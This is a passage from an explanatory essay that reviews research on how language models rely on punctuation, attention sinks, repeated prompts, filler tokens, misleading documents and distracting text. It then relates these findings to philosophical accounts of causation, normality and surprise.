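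Punctuation was both necessary and sufficient in five of GPT-2's 12 layers, one of DeepSeek's 24 and none of Gemma's. In GPT-2's last five layers, the question mark was sufficient by itself, but it is also the last token of the prompt, and language models normally produce their answer from the state at the last token. That state would probably be necessary and sufficient in late layers whatever the token was. Chauhan and colleagues ran this test only on punctuation, so we can't tell how much of the GPT-2 result is due to punctuation and how much to position.

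Another of their experiments avoids this problem. One prompt began with "Dave is nice" and the other with "Ben is purple". They copied the state at the first full stop from the second prompt into the first, then asked, "Is Ben purple?" The full stop is the same token in both prompts, so any effect must come from its state. DeepSeek's answers matched the second prompt about 20% of the time at most layers but about 60% at layer 4. GPT-2 also peaked at layer 4, while the copied state had little effect on Gemma at any layer. So in two of the three models, the full stop seems to carry information about the preceding sentence for part of the computation, and the model uses it.

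### Attention sinks

A model can also depend on a token that holds no information about the rest of the text. Each layer of a model has many attention heads, which draw on earlier tokens. Each head assigns a weight to every token it can use, then takes a weighted sum of numbers computed at those tokens. The weights must sum to 1, so a head can't give every token zero weight. When no token is relevant to a head, most of its weight usually goes to the first token, whatever that token is. Researchers call that token an attention sink.

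In Llama 405B, almost 80% of the attention in a typical prompt goes to a marker that opens the text, according to *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025). A survey, *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), reports that such attention sinks consistently fall on tokens with little content. *Unveiling and Harnessing Hidden Attention Sinks* (2024) also found them later in the text, on full stops, colons and line breaks.

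Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, discovered how much models depend on sinks while trying to make them read very long texts. To save memory, they kept only the states at the most recent tokens, but the model's predictions got much worse as soon as the first few tokens dropped out. The table shows the results for Llama-2-13B on a book, with perplexities also converted into bits.

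| States available to the model | Perplexity | Average surprisal (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Latest 1,024 tokens | 5,158 | 12.33 |
| First four tokens and latest 1,020 | 5.40 | 2.43 |
| Four line breaks and latest 1,020 | 5.60 | 2.49 |

Having any tokens in the first four positions lowered the average surprisal by about 10 bits per token. Using the book's own opening there instead of line breaks lowered it by only another 0.05 bits. The model therefore relied heavily on these tokens being present, but hardly at all on which tokens they were. Other models relied on them much less. Removing the first four tokens raised Falcon-7B's average surprisal by only a little over half a bit per token.

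The collapse makes sense if we look at the weights. Suppose a head gives 80% of its weight to the first token. If we remove that token, the other weights have to sum to 1 instead of 0.2, so each becomes five times as large. The head then adds a lot of irrelevant material to the model's states.

With the sink in place, such a head adds almost nothing, because the numbers it takes from the first token tend to be small. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in Gemma 7B that responds strongly when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the opening marker. When they changed one word in a text, such as "greatest" to "best", the change spread much further through the model's states if they had removed the marker. They conclude that sinks keep a model from mixing its tokens too much.

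A large share of attention is therefore poor evidence that a model relies on a token's meaning. Surprisal would not identify the attention sink, because a marker that opens every prompt has a surprisal of 0 bits, as does the company's "Answer in French".

Researchers still disagree about whether sinks do anything else. Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, describe a rival view that a model stores information at the sink and retrieves it later. *BOS Summary* (2026) likewise cites an argument that the sink encodes global information. The first token can't hold information about the rest of a particular prompt, because in these models a token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it. An opening marker therefore has the same state in every prompt. A later sink, such as a full stop, could both absorb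 spare attention and store context.

Attention sinks seem to depend more on how a model is built than on the text. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces GPT-2's sink partly to how the model processes position, and shows that other models have sinks without the same components. In *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) created sinks at positions they chose. A model can also work without a sink. Rizwan and colleagues cite a 15-billion-parameter model in which the first token's share of attention fell from 46.7% to 4.8% after researchers added a gate that lets heads output nothing. Rizwan and colleagues did not see this effect in their own models, which had only about a million parameters.

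### Saying everything twice

*Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2025) found that sending a prompt twice in a row often improves the answer, even though the second copy is highly predictable and adds no information. In tests of seven models without written reasoning, repetition improved results in 47 of 70 comparisons and worsened them in none, counting only differences with a p-value below 0.1. That threshold is lenient, but chance alone would have produced about as many declines as improvements.

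One task gave the model a list of 50 names and then asked for the 25th. Repeating the prompt raised Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy from 21% to 97%. The model processes the first copy of the list before it reaches the question, but when it processes the second copy, its states for the names can take the question into account.

Padding the prompt with full stops to the same length didn't help. The models therefore relied on the identity of the repeated tokens, even though those tokens added no new information. In contrast, one copy of "Answer in French" was enough in the prompt that had two. A program that deletes repeated text because it is predictable could make some answers worse.

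When the models reasoned in writing first, repetition made little difference, with five wins, one loss and 22 ties. Leviathan and colleagues expected this because written reasoning often begins by restating the question.

They ran their tests in early 2025, but Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (2025) reports similar gains in newer models. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on competition mathematics problems rose from 45% to 51% when the prompt contained each problem five times instead of once. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on generated arithmetic problems rose from 53% to 68% with ten copies of each problem.

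### Text that means nothing

Greenblatt also tried filler tokens, which have nothing to do with the problem. The model had to answer immediately after them, without written reasoning. The table shows results for Opus 4.5 on 907 competition problems.

| What followed the problem | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 45% |
| A statement that filler would follow, but no filler | 46% |
| Dots | 50% |
| The numbers from 1 to 300 | 51% |
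| 300 words of lorem ipsum, the printers' dummy text | 51% |

The statement alone had almost no effect, so the gain came from the filler. Overall accuracy on these problems depended far more on whether there was any filler than on which filler it was.

An earlier experiment shows how dots could help. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained small models to search lists of codes for three whose digits in each place add up to a multiple of 10. For example, 10, 73 and 27 qualify, because 1 + 7 + 2 = 10 and 0 + 3 + 7 = 10. A list of 12 codes has 66 pairs, and a model can add up a different pair at each dot, then check whether any remaining code completes it. The models learned to solve the task perfectly with dots but failed without them.

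Dots let a model do more calculations in parallel, but not an arbitrarily long series of steps in which each depends on the last. For that, the model has to write down intermediate results. Pfau and colleagues could teach their models to use dots only with specially designed training examples, which Opus 4.5 didn't need. They also cite tests in which Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 gained nothing from filler.

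Filler can also lower accuracy. Counting to 300 raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on the competition problems from 46% to 53%, but counting to 100 lowered it on generated arithmetic from 53% to 32%. It isn't clear why. Filler sometimes changes how a model responds as well as how it calculates. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) found that lists of animals, fruits or colours cut Qwen3.5-397B's accuracy on multiplication from about 91% to almost zero. The model also switched from short answers to long ones.

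### Moving the dots' states to another problem

If a model uses filler dots to work on a problem, its internal states at those dots should contain some of the results. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) tested this with questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?" Filler after the question raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 54% to about 72%, but filler before the question didn't help.

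They then used a form of activation patching on pairs of questions that differed only in the fact. For example, Mozart died at 35 and Schubert at 31, so the answers to their questions would be 128 and 124. The researchers would run the Schubert question, save the states at its 100 dots, and use them to replace the states at the dots after the Mozart question. The dots are the same tokens in both prompts, so only their states change.

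Across 500 pairs, the other question's answer typically rose from 96th to 11th in the model's ranking of possible answers, and the model gave that answer 13% of the time. In a similar test with systems of equations, the transplant changed 35% of the answers, but the model gave the other problem's answer only 6% of the time. Complete swaps were uncommon, perhaps because the model could still read the original question, but the large changes in ranking show that it also relied on the states at the dots.

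The states' positions also mattered. In questions that required adding two facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, Brauer and colleagues could often read the first number from the states at 12 particular positions. Transplanting only those 12 states produced 93% of the effect of transplanting all 53. Transplanting the other 41 had little effect and never swapped an answer.

Counting and the alphabet worked about as well as dots, but scrambling the numbers or letters made accuracy level off about 10 points lower. Scrambling keeps the same tokens but makes each one harder to predict, so the less surprising filler was more useful here.

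### When the choice of filler matters

Baherwani and colleagues tested 13 models, several of them newer than those Greenblatt tested. They compared accuracy on multi-step arithmetic and four-digit multiplication with and without the numbers from 1 to 100 as filler. Here are six of the models.

| Model | Arithmetic: without, with filler | Multiplication: without, with filler |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.7%, 91.7% | 65.7%, 72.8% |
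| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8%, 57.0% | 71.8%, 81.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0%, 61.7% | 96.0%, 97.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8%, 99.9% | 98.5%, 100% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5%, 32.7% | 70.6%, 77.9% |
| GLM-5 | 11.9%, 13.4% | 42.2%, 39.2% |

The 30-point gain for Opus 4.6 may be an overestimate. The researchers couldn't insert filler directly into that model's replies, which may have biased the sample of answers. GPT-5.5 had almost no room to improve.

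The best filler also varied with the model and the prompt. Counting helped Opus 4.5 more than other filler did, but it did not help Qwen3-235B with multiplication. The kinds of filler that harmed Qwen3-235B most when the prompt contained no worked examples helped it most when the prompt contained five or ten. So a model can rely on a token's identity even when the token has no bearing on the question.

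Without worked examples, some filler improved Qwen3-235B's multiplication even when Baherwani and colleagues blocked the filler from attending to anything before it. The states at the filler then contained nothing about the numbers to be multiplied, so the model can't have used them to work on the problem. The filler may have helped by changing the positions of later tokens or by drawing attention away from other tokens, much as a sink does. So a gain in accuracy isn't enough to show that a model uses filler to work on a problem. We also need evidence that the states at the filler depend on the problem and affect the answer, as the transplants provide for DeepSeek V3.

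## What do models do with rare inputs?

When researchers gave models documents containing false answers, the models were less likely to repeat an answer the further it was from the truth. If models relied on inputs because they were surprising, the strangest claim in a prompt would usually change the answer most.

### Claims too strange to adopt

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) asked six models 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places. Each model answered once from memory and once with a document that contained an answer. The researchers altered the answers in the documents by multiplying numbers by factors of 0.1 to 10, moving years by up to a century, and replacing names with variants that ranged from "slight" to "comical". "Bob Green", for example, could become "Rob Greene", "Bilgorn Grevalle" or "Blob Lawnface".

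When asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, a drug for agitation, GPT-4o answered 20 mg from memory. The correct answer was 30 mg.

| Dose in the document (mg) | GPT-4o's answer (mg) |
|---|---|
| 3 | 20 |
| 12 | 20 |
| 30 | 30 |
| 45 | 45 |
| 300 | 20 |

The figure of 300 mg is presumably the most surprising of the five to a model that would have answered 20, but it had no effect compared with giving no document. This is sensible, because a surprising number can mean that the fact is unexpected or that the document is wrong, and a dose ten times too high is more likely to be a misprint. Bayesian surprise about the dose is low for a reader who blames the document. As before, though, reliance depends on the alternative, since replacing a document that gave 30 mg with one that gave 300 mg did change the answer, from 30 to 20.

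Wu and colleagues say that models adopt documents less often the further the documents depart from the model's own belief, but their graphs measure distance from the correct answer. The two distances can differ. In the olanzapine example, 12 is closer to the model's own answer than 45 is, yet GPT-4o rejected 12 and adopted 45.

They also found that models adopted the document's answer less often when they had been more confident in their own. For every 10-percentage-point increase in the probability a model assigned to its own answer, adoption fell by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject.

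The models still adopted many false claims. When a model's own answer was right and the document was wrong, Claude Opus followed the document 31% of the time, GPT-4o 61% and GPT-3.5 63%. These are models from 2024, and the prompt told them to use the document, which explains some of these errors. GPT-4 followed wrong documents less often when the prompt invited it to use its own judgment.

### How far a context persuades a model

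*Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues, 2024) measures this kind of influence with two scores. A context's persuasion score is how much it changes the probabilities of a model's answers to a given question, compared with their average over all the contexts that might come before the question. This is the context's specific surprise with the question held fixed. The susceptibility score of a question and its subject is the average persuasion score of those contexts, which equals the mutual information between context and answer.

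Suppose a model reads either "The capital of Slovenia is Ljubljana" or "The capital of Slovenia is Oz", equally often, before we ask for the capital. It always answers "Ljubljana" after the true statement. After the false one, it answers "Ljubljana" 80% of the time and "Oz" the other 20%, so it answers "Ljubljana" 90% of the time overall. The persuasion scores are 0.15 bits for the true statement and 0.06 bits for the false one, and their average, the susceptibility, is 0.11 bits. If we instead ask about an invented country, and the model repeats whichever of two capitals the context gives, each context has a persuasion score of 1 bit, and so the susceptibility is 1 bit.

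A context's persuasion score can't exceed its surprisal, for the reason we saw with specific surprise. Du and colleagues tested 600 contexts for each topic and gave them equal weight, so each had a surprisal of about 9.2 bits. Differences in their persuasion scores therefore can't come from rarity within the sample.

Researchers tested six Pythia models on 122 topics, such as capitals and official languages. Depending on the model, contexts that mentioned the question's subject were more persuasive than those that didn't in 95–100% of topics for open questions and 83–100% for yes-or-no questions. Half the subjects were real and half were invented. For the model with 6.9 billion parameters, answers about real subjects were significantly less susceptible to context than answers about invented ones in 73 of the 122 topics for open questions and 61 for yes-or-no questions. Susceptibility also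 tended to be lower when a subject and its correct answer often appeared together in the training data, although the correlation was only −0.23.

Rarity affects which inputs a model relies on, but indirectly. When the subject is rare, the model has learned less about it from training, so it relies more on information about it in the prompt, and the words that influence the answer may be quite ordinary.

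A persuasion score doesn't show which way the answer moved. If the statement about Oz made a model answer "Zagreb", the score could be high even though the model had not accepted the statement. In *How Persuasive is Your Context?*, Nguyen, Du and colleagues (2025) instead score how far a context moves the model's answers towards a chosen target.

### Irrelevant clauses in mathematics problems

Models also respond to text that has no bearing on the question. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) added irrelevant information to school math problems in a test called GSM-IC, and accuracy fell dramatically. Telling the model to ignore irrelevant information helped, as did sampling several solutions and taking the most common answer.

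*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) includes a test called GSM-NoOp, in which math problems contain one added clause that seems relevant but isn't needed for the answer. The models' accuracy fell by up to 65%, according to Apple, where the researchers worked.

As with changed names, a real loss of accuracy here means that some outputs changed when they should not have. But it can be hard to write a clause that seems relevant and isn't. Suppose we add to the apple problem that 2 of the 15 apples were rotten. A model may subtract them because it fails to ignore an irrelevant detail, or because it interprets the problem to mean that nobody would buy a rotten apple. In the second case, its answer is based on a different reading of the problem from the one used to score the test.

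*How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) avoids much of this ambiguity by generating each problem from a diagram of how its quantities depend on one another, so the irrelevant ones are known exactly. The distractors still led models to take wrong steps and make more arithmetic errors. Training on problems with strong distractors made models more robust.

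Newer models seem to cope better with a single distracting clause, since only GPT-4o-mini's performance collapsed in the 2026 test of distracting context mentioned earlier. Large amounts of irrelevant text are harder for them. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested models on 306 questions about past conversations, giving them either the full history of about 113,000 tokens or just the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did much better with the short version. Claude models had the largest gap, mostly because they declined to answer when they were unsure. The Decoder's *Yet another study finds that overloading LLMs with information leads to worse results* points out that Chroma benefits from results like this because it sells a database for finding relevant text.

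Irrelevant text can distract a model without being surprising. The irrelevant clauses in GSM-NoOp distracted models because they resembled the kind of information that matters in a word problem.

### Words that become likelier because they appeared

A random word is a better test of the effect of rarity alone. In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) put a short text before a factual question and measured how it changed the probabilities of the next token. Sometimes the text was one random word, as in "Promotion. Greece is located on the continent of". The random word became more probable as the answer, although it had nothing to do with Greece. Niu and colleagues call this contextual entrainment and found it in all five models they tested, the largest of which had 13 billion parameters.

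Without the added text, the distracting tokens usually had probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. The text could make them 10 to 100 times more probable, lowering their surprisal by 3.3 to 6.6 bits. But a token that goes from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 is still very unlikely to be the answer. So the model relies on the random word for its exact probabilities, but hardly ever for its answer.

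We should expect some entrainment from a system that predicts text, because a word that has occurred once in a document is much more likely than usual to occur again. In Llama-3.1-8B, entrainment depends on a small number of attention heads. When Niu and colleagues turned off 36 of the model's 1,024 heads, the distracting word in questions about capital cities fell from about 38th to 1,290th in the model's ranking of possible answers. Without any distracting text, that word ranked about 1,757th. The correct answer stayed first throughout.

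One of their results does favour surprisal. When placed before a question about Greece, the false statement "Japan is in Africa" raised the probability of "Africa" more than the true statement "Japan is in Asia" raised the probability of "Asia". Neither statement was about Greece, but the false one conflicted with what the model had learned.

*Better and Worse with Scale* (Kukreja, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured how entrainment changes with model size in Cerebras-GPT, an older model family. The table shows how much the text raised the distracting token's logit, the score that a model converts into a probability. An increase of 1 makes a token about 2.7 times as probable relative to a token whose logit stays the same.

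| Text before "The capital of Germany is" | 111 million parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| False answer ("The capital of Germany is Munich") | 9.69 | 2.30 |
| Related fact ("The Eiffel Tower is in Paris") | 7.06 | 3.90 |
| Random word ("Calculator") | 0.82 | 1.97 |

The larger model was less influenced by false statements but more likely to copy random words. At both sizes, the random word had the smallest effect of the three, although it was the most out of place.

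Larger models may not always resist false statements better. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, measured the probability of repeating a whole sentence and included newer models. As model size increased, the effect of true statements shrank, as in the other study, but the effect of false statements grew slightly. The studies used different models and measures, so it isn't clear which difference explains the disagreement.

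Liu and Chu also checked whether the models' answers changed. They compared base models, which have only learned to continue text, with versions trained to follow instructions. The results are averages over three models of each kind.

| Statement before the question | Base models | Instruction-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68% correct | 80% correct |
| True, but about something else | 36% | 76% |
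| False, and about the subject of the question | 30% | 63% |

A true but irrelevant statement such as "Paris is part of France" nearly halved the base models' accuracy on questions such as which country Tokyo is in. The base models may have continued the pattern instead of answering. The instruction-trained models lost only 4 points. The last row is harder to interpret, because a model that reads "Tokyo is part of France" and then answers "France" may be following the prompt, as the models in *ClashEval* did.

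### When the odd sentence is also the answer

Rare inputs can also be relevant. Planted trigger phrases, for example, can be both rare and decisive. The same is true of the needle in a needle-in-a-haystack test, a popular way to check whether models can use long prompts. The tester inserts a sentence (the needle) into a long text (the haystack) and asks a question that only the needle answers.

If a model answers correctly in a needle-in-a-haystack test, it relies on the needle (the information inserted into a long text), since it couldn't have known the answer otherwise. But the needle usually differs from the text around it, shares words with the question, and contains the answer, so success doesn't show which of these properties helped the model find it. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024) criticises the test partly because a needle unrelated to the surrounding text is easier to retrieve.

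Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues (2025), in *NOLIMA*, removed most of the words shared by the question and the needle. For the question "Which character has been to Helsinki?", the needle is a sentence about Yuki living next to the Kiasma museum, which is in Helsinki. GPT-4o got 99.3% of such questions right with short texts but only 69.7% with texts of 32,000 tokens. The needles were still out of place in the surrounding text, but that was not enough for the model to find them reliably. Chroma points out that 72.4% of the questions need outside knowledge, such as where the museum is. The model evidently had that knowledge, given its score on short texts, but it may be harder to apply in long ones.

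Chroma tested 18 models, varying how similar the needle was to the question and to the haystack. It measured similarity with embeddings, which is not the same as measuring surprisal. As the input got longer, accuracy fell faster when the needle was less similar to the question.

The effect of similarity to the haystack is less clear. Chroma used two haystacks, one of essays by the investor Paul Graham and one of research papers, and wrote needles to match each. In the essays, models found the research needles more easily than the essay needles. In the research papers, there was almost no difference. Being out of place may have helped needles in both haystacks if the research needles were also easier to find in any text. This is plausible because the research needles were more similar to their questions. Suppose each advantage is worth 5 points. In the essays, the research needles would have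 both advantages and lead by 10 points. In the papers, each kind of needle would have one advantage, so they would score the same. Chroma says that two topics are too few for a general conclusion.

Another result from Chroma suggests that models don't depend much on a needle's oddness. When Chroma put the sentences of a haystack in random order, all 18 models did better at finding the needle. Shuffling should make the needle stand out less, because every other sentence is out of place too. But the coherent text may have been distracting in some other way.

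Chroma also planted sentences that nearly answered the question. The needle stated the best writing advice the narrator had received from a college classmate, while one distractor stated the best advice from a college professor. A model that only looked for sentences that didn't belong among research papers couldn't tell the needle from the distractor. With four distractors, it would choose correctly about one time in five. Even one distractor lowered accuracy, and some distractors lowered it more than others.

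To separate surprisal from task relevance, we could plant an odd sentence that doesn't answer the question and ask about an ordinary sentence from the original text, much as the earlier two-by-two test varied names and questions separately. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) instead adds a second needle to some of the *NOLIMA* questions that either agrees with or contradicts world knowledge, and models have to cite the sentences that support their answers. If a planted sentence placed the Kiasma museum in Oslo, for example, the answer and citations would help show whether a model had used the text or its memory.

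Models can fail to copy a surprising word correctly even when the task requires it. Chroma asked models to copy a long series such as "apple apple apple", with a single "apples" somewhere in it. Once the pattern is established, almost all the surprisal is in that one word. Yet as the series grew to as many as 10,000 words, models increasingly put the odd word in the wrong place or kept repeating the common one. They placed it correctly most often when it came near the beginning.

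## When is it right to single out the unusual input?

People say that a struck match, not the oxygen, caused a fire. Mill thought this preference had no scientific basis. The legal philosophers Hart and Honoré proposed that we treat the oxygen as a background condition because it is normally there. If the preference has a good basis of another kind, the same reasoning might justify explaining a model's output by the most unusual part of the prompt.

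### Abnormal causes

Hitchcock and Knobe (2009), in *Cause and Norm*, defend the preference for unusual causes. A student who fails a test might not have failed if she had drunk less the night before, or if a lion had eaten the teacher. Both may be true, but only the first is worth thinking about. Hitchcock and Knobe argue that people mostly imagine replacing something abnormal with something more normal. If the outcome would then have been different, they call the abnormal thing a cause.

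In one experiment, people read about a philosophy department that lets administrative assistants take pens from the receptionist's desk but expects professors to buy their own. An assistant and a professor each take a pen, and later the receptionist needs one and has none left. On a scale from 1 to 7, agreement that the professor caused the problem averaged 5.2, while agreement that the assistant caused it averaged 2.8. Blame can't be the whole explanation, because people also rated two wires differently, and wires can't be blamed. In that story, a machine short-circuits because a black wire and a red wire touch the battery at the same time, and only the black one is supposed to touch it. Agreement that the red wire caused the short circuit averaged 4.9, compared with 2.7 for the black wire.

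Hitchcock and Knobe think the habit of singling out what is unusual is useful because it directs attention to what we should change. Suppose a journal rejects a paper because the reviewer objects to using "and" more than three times a page. A more ordinary reviewer or a paper with hardly any "and" in it would have prevented the rejection, but only the ordinary reviewer is sensible to aim for next time. Similarly, if stray characters in one message make a model answer in the wrong language, it is usually better to remove them than to rewrite instructions that work for every other message. So it is reasonable to look at the unusual input first when fixing a fault, even if the model also relies on the instructions.

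### Ranking causes by normality

In *Graded Causation and Defaults*, Halpern and Hitchcock (2013) turn this idea into a formal rule. To show that the match was a cause of the fire, we need what they call a witness, which is a scenario with no struck match and no fire. In the witness for the oxygen, somebody strikes the match but there is no oxygen and so no fire.

This account ranks scenarios by how normal they are. Something counts as a cause only if it has a witness, meaning a scenario in which changing it prevents the effect, that is at least as normal as what actually happened. If several causes pass this test, the best is the one with the most normal witness. When a struck match starts a fire, the rule picks the striking of the match, because an unstruck match in ordinary air is normal enough to pass and a room without oxygen is not. In a laboratory chamber that normally contains no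 oxygen, the presence of oxygen would pass as well.

Fire works the same way in the chamber as anywhere else. Halpern and Hitchcock therefore distinguish the causal structure, which we could test by intervening and which they regard as objective, from the normality ranking, which can depend on context and values. Reliance belongs to the causal structure, so a model's reliance on an instruction stays the same when that instruction becomes more common, even if people become less willing to call it the cause.

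Both parts of this theory have critics. *Following the FAD* reports experiments in which people's causal judgments did not match the theory. McDonald (2024), in *Norms in Actual Causation*, accepts that norms affect what people call a cause but argues that the evidence better supports an account in which causation itself does not depend on norms.

### When either cause would do

People don't always favour the abnormal cause. *Normality and actual causal strength* (Icard, Kominsky and Knobe, 2017) reports two experiments with 480 people each, of whom 426 and 370 remained after the researchers excluded those who had misunderstood the story. Each person read one short story in which two factors were followed by an outcome. In one story, Billy and Suzy enter a room and set off a motion detector. Some people read that the detector needs two people to set it off, and others that one is enough.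 The researchers also varied whether Billy was breaking a rule by being there. The second experiment used improbable events instead of broken rules. People then rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that the factor in question had caused the outcome.

| | Rating when abnormal | Rating when normal |
|---|---|---|
| Broken rule, both factors needed | 5.61 | 3.37 |
| Broken rule, either enough | 3.25 | 4.18 |
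| Improbable event, both factors needed | 5.58 | 4.58 |
| Improbable event, either enough | 3.89 | 4.67 |

Abnormality raised the ratings when the outcome needed both factors and lowered them when either would do. Icard and colleagues had predicted this from a formula. They suppose that people imagine the factor as sometimes absent and sometimes present, in proportion to how normal each is. When they imagine it absent, they ask whether the outcome would still have happened. When they imagine it present, they ask whether it would have been enough even if other circumstances had varied. The strength of a cause is then

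strength = p(absent) × necessity + p(present) × sufficiency

Let p be the probability of the factor and q that of the other factor. If the outcome needs both factors, the necessity is 1 and the sufficiency is q, so the strength is 1 − p + pq, which is higher for rarer factors. If either factor is enough and both are present, the necessity is 0 and the sufficiency is 1, so the strength is p, which is lower for rarer factors.

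Suppose 99% of a company's prompts contain the instruction "Reply in the customer's language", and one customer in 1,000 writes in Welsh. The model replies in Welsh only when it gets both the instruction and a Welsh message; otherwise, it replies in English. The formula gives the Welsh message a strength of 0.99999 and the instruction a strength of 0.01. But changing either one would make the model reply in English, so it relies on both.

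Now suppose a model forwards messages to a human if they contain "complaint", which 20% of them do, or "solicitor", which 1% do. In a message with both words, the formula gives "complaint", the more common word, a strength of 0.2 and "solicitor" a strength of 0.01. Deleting either word alone wouldn't change the outcome. Surprisal would presumably rank the rarer input first in both examples. It therefore matches people's causal judgments only when the output requires both inputs, and it can't show whether that is the case.

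People can also give an ordinary factor less credit when another factor is unusual. In an earlier study that Icard and colleagues describe, Alex wins a game if a coin comes up heads and two dice total more than some number. People were less inclined to say that he won because of the coin when the dice had to total more than 11 than when they had to total more than 2, although he needed heads either way. Similarly, an odd phrase in a prompt may make an explainer overlook an instruction that is just as necessary.

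There are two reasons to be cautious about applying these experiments to surprisal. First, normality includes rules as well as frequencies. In a version of the pen story where professors always took pens against the rules and assistants never took any, people still tended to name the professor, even though the professor's behaviour was more predictable. Second, unusual events can change what the people in a story know or expect, which Kirfel and Lagnado describe as an often neglected factor in *Statistical norm effects in causal cognition*. Any part of the effect that comes from this would not carry over to words in a prompt.

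### Why this output and not the usual one?

A "why" question often contains an unstated comparison. In *Making a Difference*, Lipton takes an example from Hart and Honoré about a famine in India. A peasant blames the drought, while an official at the World Health Organization blames the government for not storing enough food. They needn't disagree, because the drought may explain why India has a famine this year and not in other years, while the lack of stores may explain why India has one and other countries don't.

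Lipton calls such explanations contrastive. He suggests that we explain why one thing happened and not another by citing a cause that has no counterpart in the other case. Suppose Smith develops paresis, a late effect of syphilis, and Jones doesn't. Smith's syphilis is a cause of his paresis either way, but it explains the difference between the two men only if Jones never had syphilis.

As with "Answer in French", the right explanation of the Welsh reply depends on which other reply we compare it with. The customer's language explains why the model answered her in Welsh and the previous customer in English. The instruction explains why she got a Welsh reply when another company's assistant, which uses the same model without that instruction, answered an identical message in English.

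People who single out an unusual input usually want to know why the output wasn't the usual one, and they may well be right to single it out for that purpose. They are making the same choice as someone who computes Shapley values with typical prompts as the baseline. But they would be wrong to conclude from this that the model relies less on what the prompt shares with typical ones.

Even with a clear contrast, the most unusual input may be the wrong one. Suppose the customer was called Xanthippe. Her name and her language both distinguish her message from a typical one, and the name is probably rarer. Lipton leaves open how to choose when there are several differences. We could look at how the model replies to Welsh messages from people with other names and to English messages from other people called Xanthippe. If it answers every Welsh message in Welsh and every English one in English,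 the name made no difference.

Lipton says we would ideally compare a case with itself, such as Smith, who has paresis, with Smith as he would have been without it. We can't observe the second Smith, so we use Jones as a substitute. With a language model, we can get much closer to the ideal, because we can run the same prompt again with one part changed.

### A hundred heads in a row

Sometimes we can't run the prompt again, perhaps because the provider has withdrawn the model, and have to judge from a single strange case. Bayes' theorem shows how much such a case can support a hypothesis H. If E is the evidence,

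P(H|E) / P(H) = P(E|H) / P(E)

When the evidence is improbable, P(E) is small, so observing it can greatly raise the probability of the hypothesis. This happens only if the evidence is much more likely under that hypothesis than it is on average across all hypotheses.

With a fair coin, 100 heads in a row and any one irregular sequence of 100 tosses have the same probability, 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and so the same surprisal of 100 bits. Suppose one coin in a million has two heads, the rest are fair, and we pick one at random to toss. After 100 heads, the probability that the coin we toss has two heads rises from one in a million to almost 1. After the irregular sequence, it falls to 0. We learn different things about the coin from the two sequences because one hypothesis predicts 100 heads and no similar hypothesis predicts the irregular sequence.

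This is close to Paul Horwich's account of surprise, which Baras (2019) examines in *Why Do Certain States of Affairs Call Out for Explanation*. Horwich proposed that an event is surprising only if it casts serious doubt on the beliefs that made it seem improbable, for example when an alternative to those beliefs would have made it likely. He did not think surprising evidence has any special force of its own.

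An alternative invented to fit the result can still be improbable, which answers the objection that we can invent one for anything. Suppose there is one chance in a million that a magician controlled the coin, and he was equally likely to want any of the 2¹⁰⁰ sequences. The tosses make the hypothesis that he wanted exactly that irregular sequence 2¹⁰⁰ times more probable, but this only raises it to one in a million, the probability that there was a magician in the first place. We have learned which sequence he would have wanted, but we have no more reason to believe there was a magician.

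Horwich therefore counts only alternatives that were not negligible to begin with. Baras replies that the conclusion then follows from Bayes' theorem alone, and surprise contributes nothing. This is a problem for philosophers who want surprise to be an independent reason for seeking an explanation, but it helps us explain models. We can judge an odd input by how plausible it was beforehand that the input would have an effect, and by how well that effect would account for what happened.

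Schlesinger and Harker object that a run of 100 heads would amaze us even if we knew for certain that the coin was fair. Baras answers that being amazed isn't the same as having a reason to look for a cause. If we knew the coin was fair, we should attribute the run to chance, however amazed we were. *Why throwing 92 heads in a row is not surprising* goes further and argues that such a run isn't surprising at all.

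*Another non-anthropic paradox*, a discussion on LessWrong, points out that an irregular sequence can also be significant if somebody picked it out beforehand. If a stranger had written the sequence down and sealed it in an envelope before the tosses, we would suspect a trick. Similarly, a strange phrase in a prompt means more if somebody suspected it before seeing the output than if they went looking for something strange afterwards.

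Improbable evidence can count against a belief before we have an alternative in mind. Arbital's *Strictly confused* gives the example of a coin that we think lands heads 90% of the time but that produces a random-looking sequence. If the belief were true, we would expect about 47 bits of surprisal in 100 tosses. If half the tosses are tails, we get about 174 bits, so something is probably wrong with the belief. This test compares surprisal with its expected value, the entropy. It can't flag 100 heads in a row from a supposedly fair coin, because every sequence of 100 tosses has exactly the expected 100 bits. For a prompt, a similar result would show that our model of the *text* was poor, but not which part of the text affected the output.

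### From one odd case to a cause

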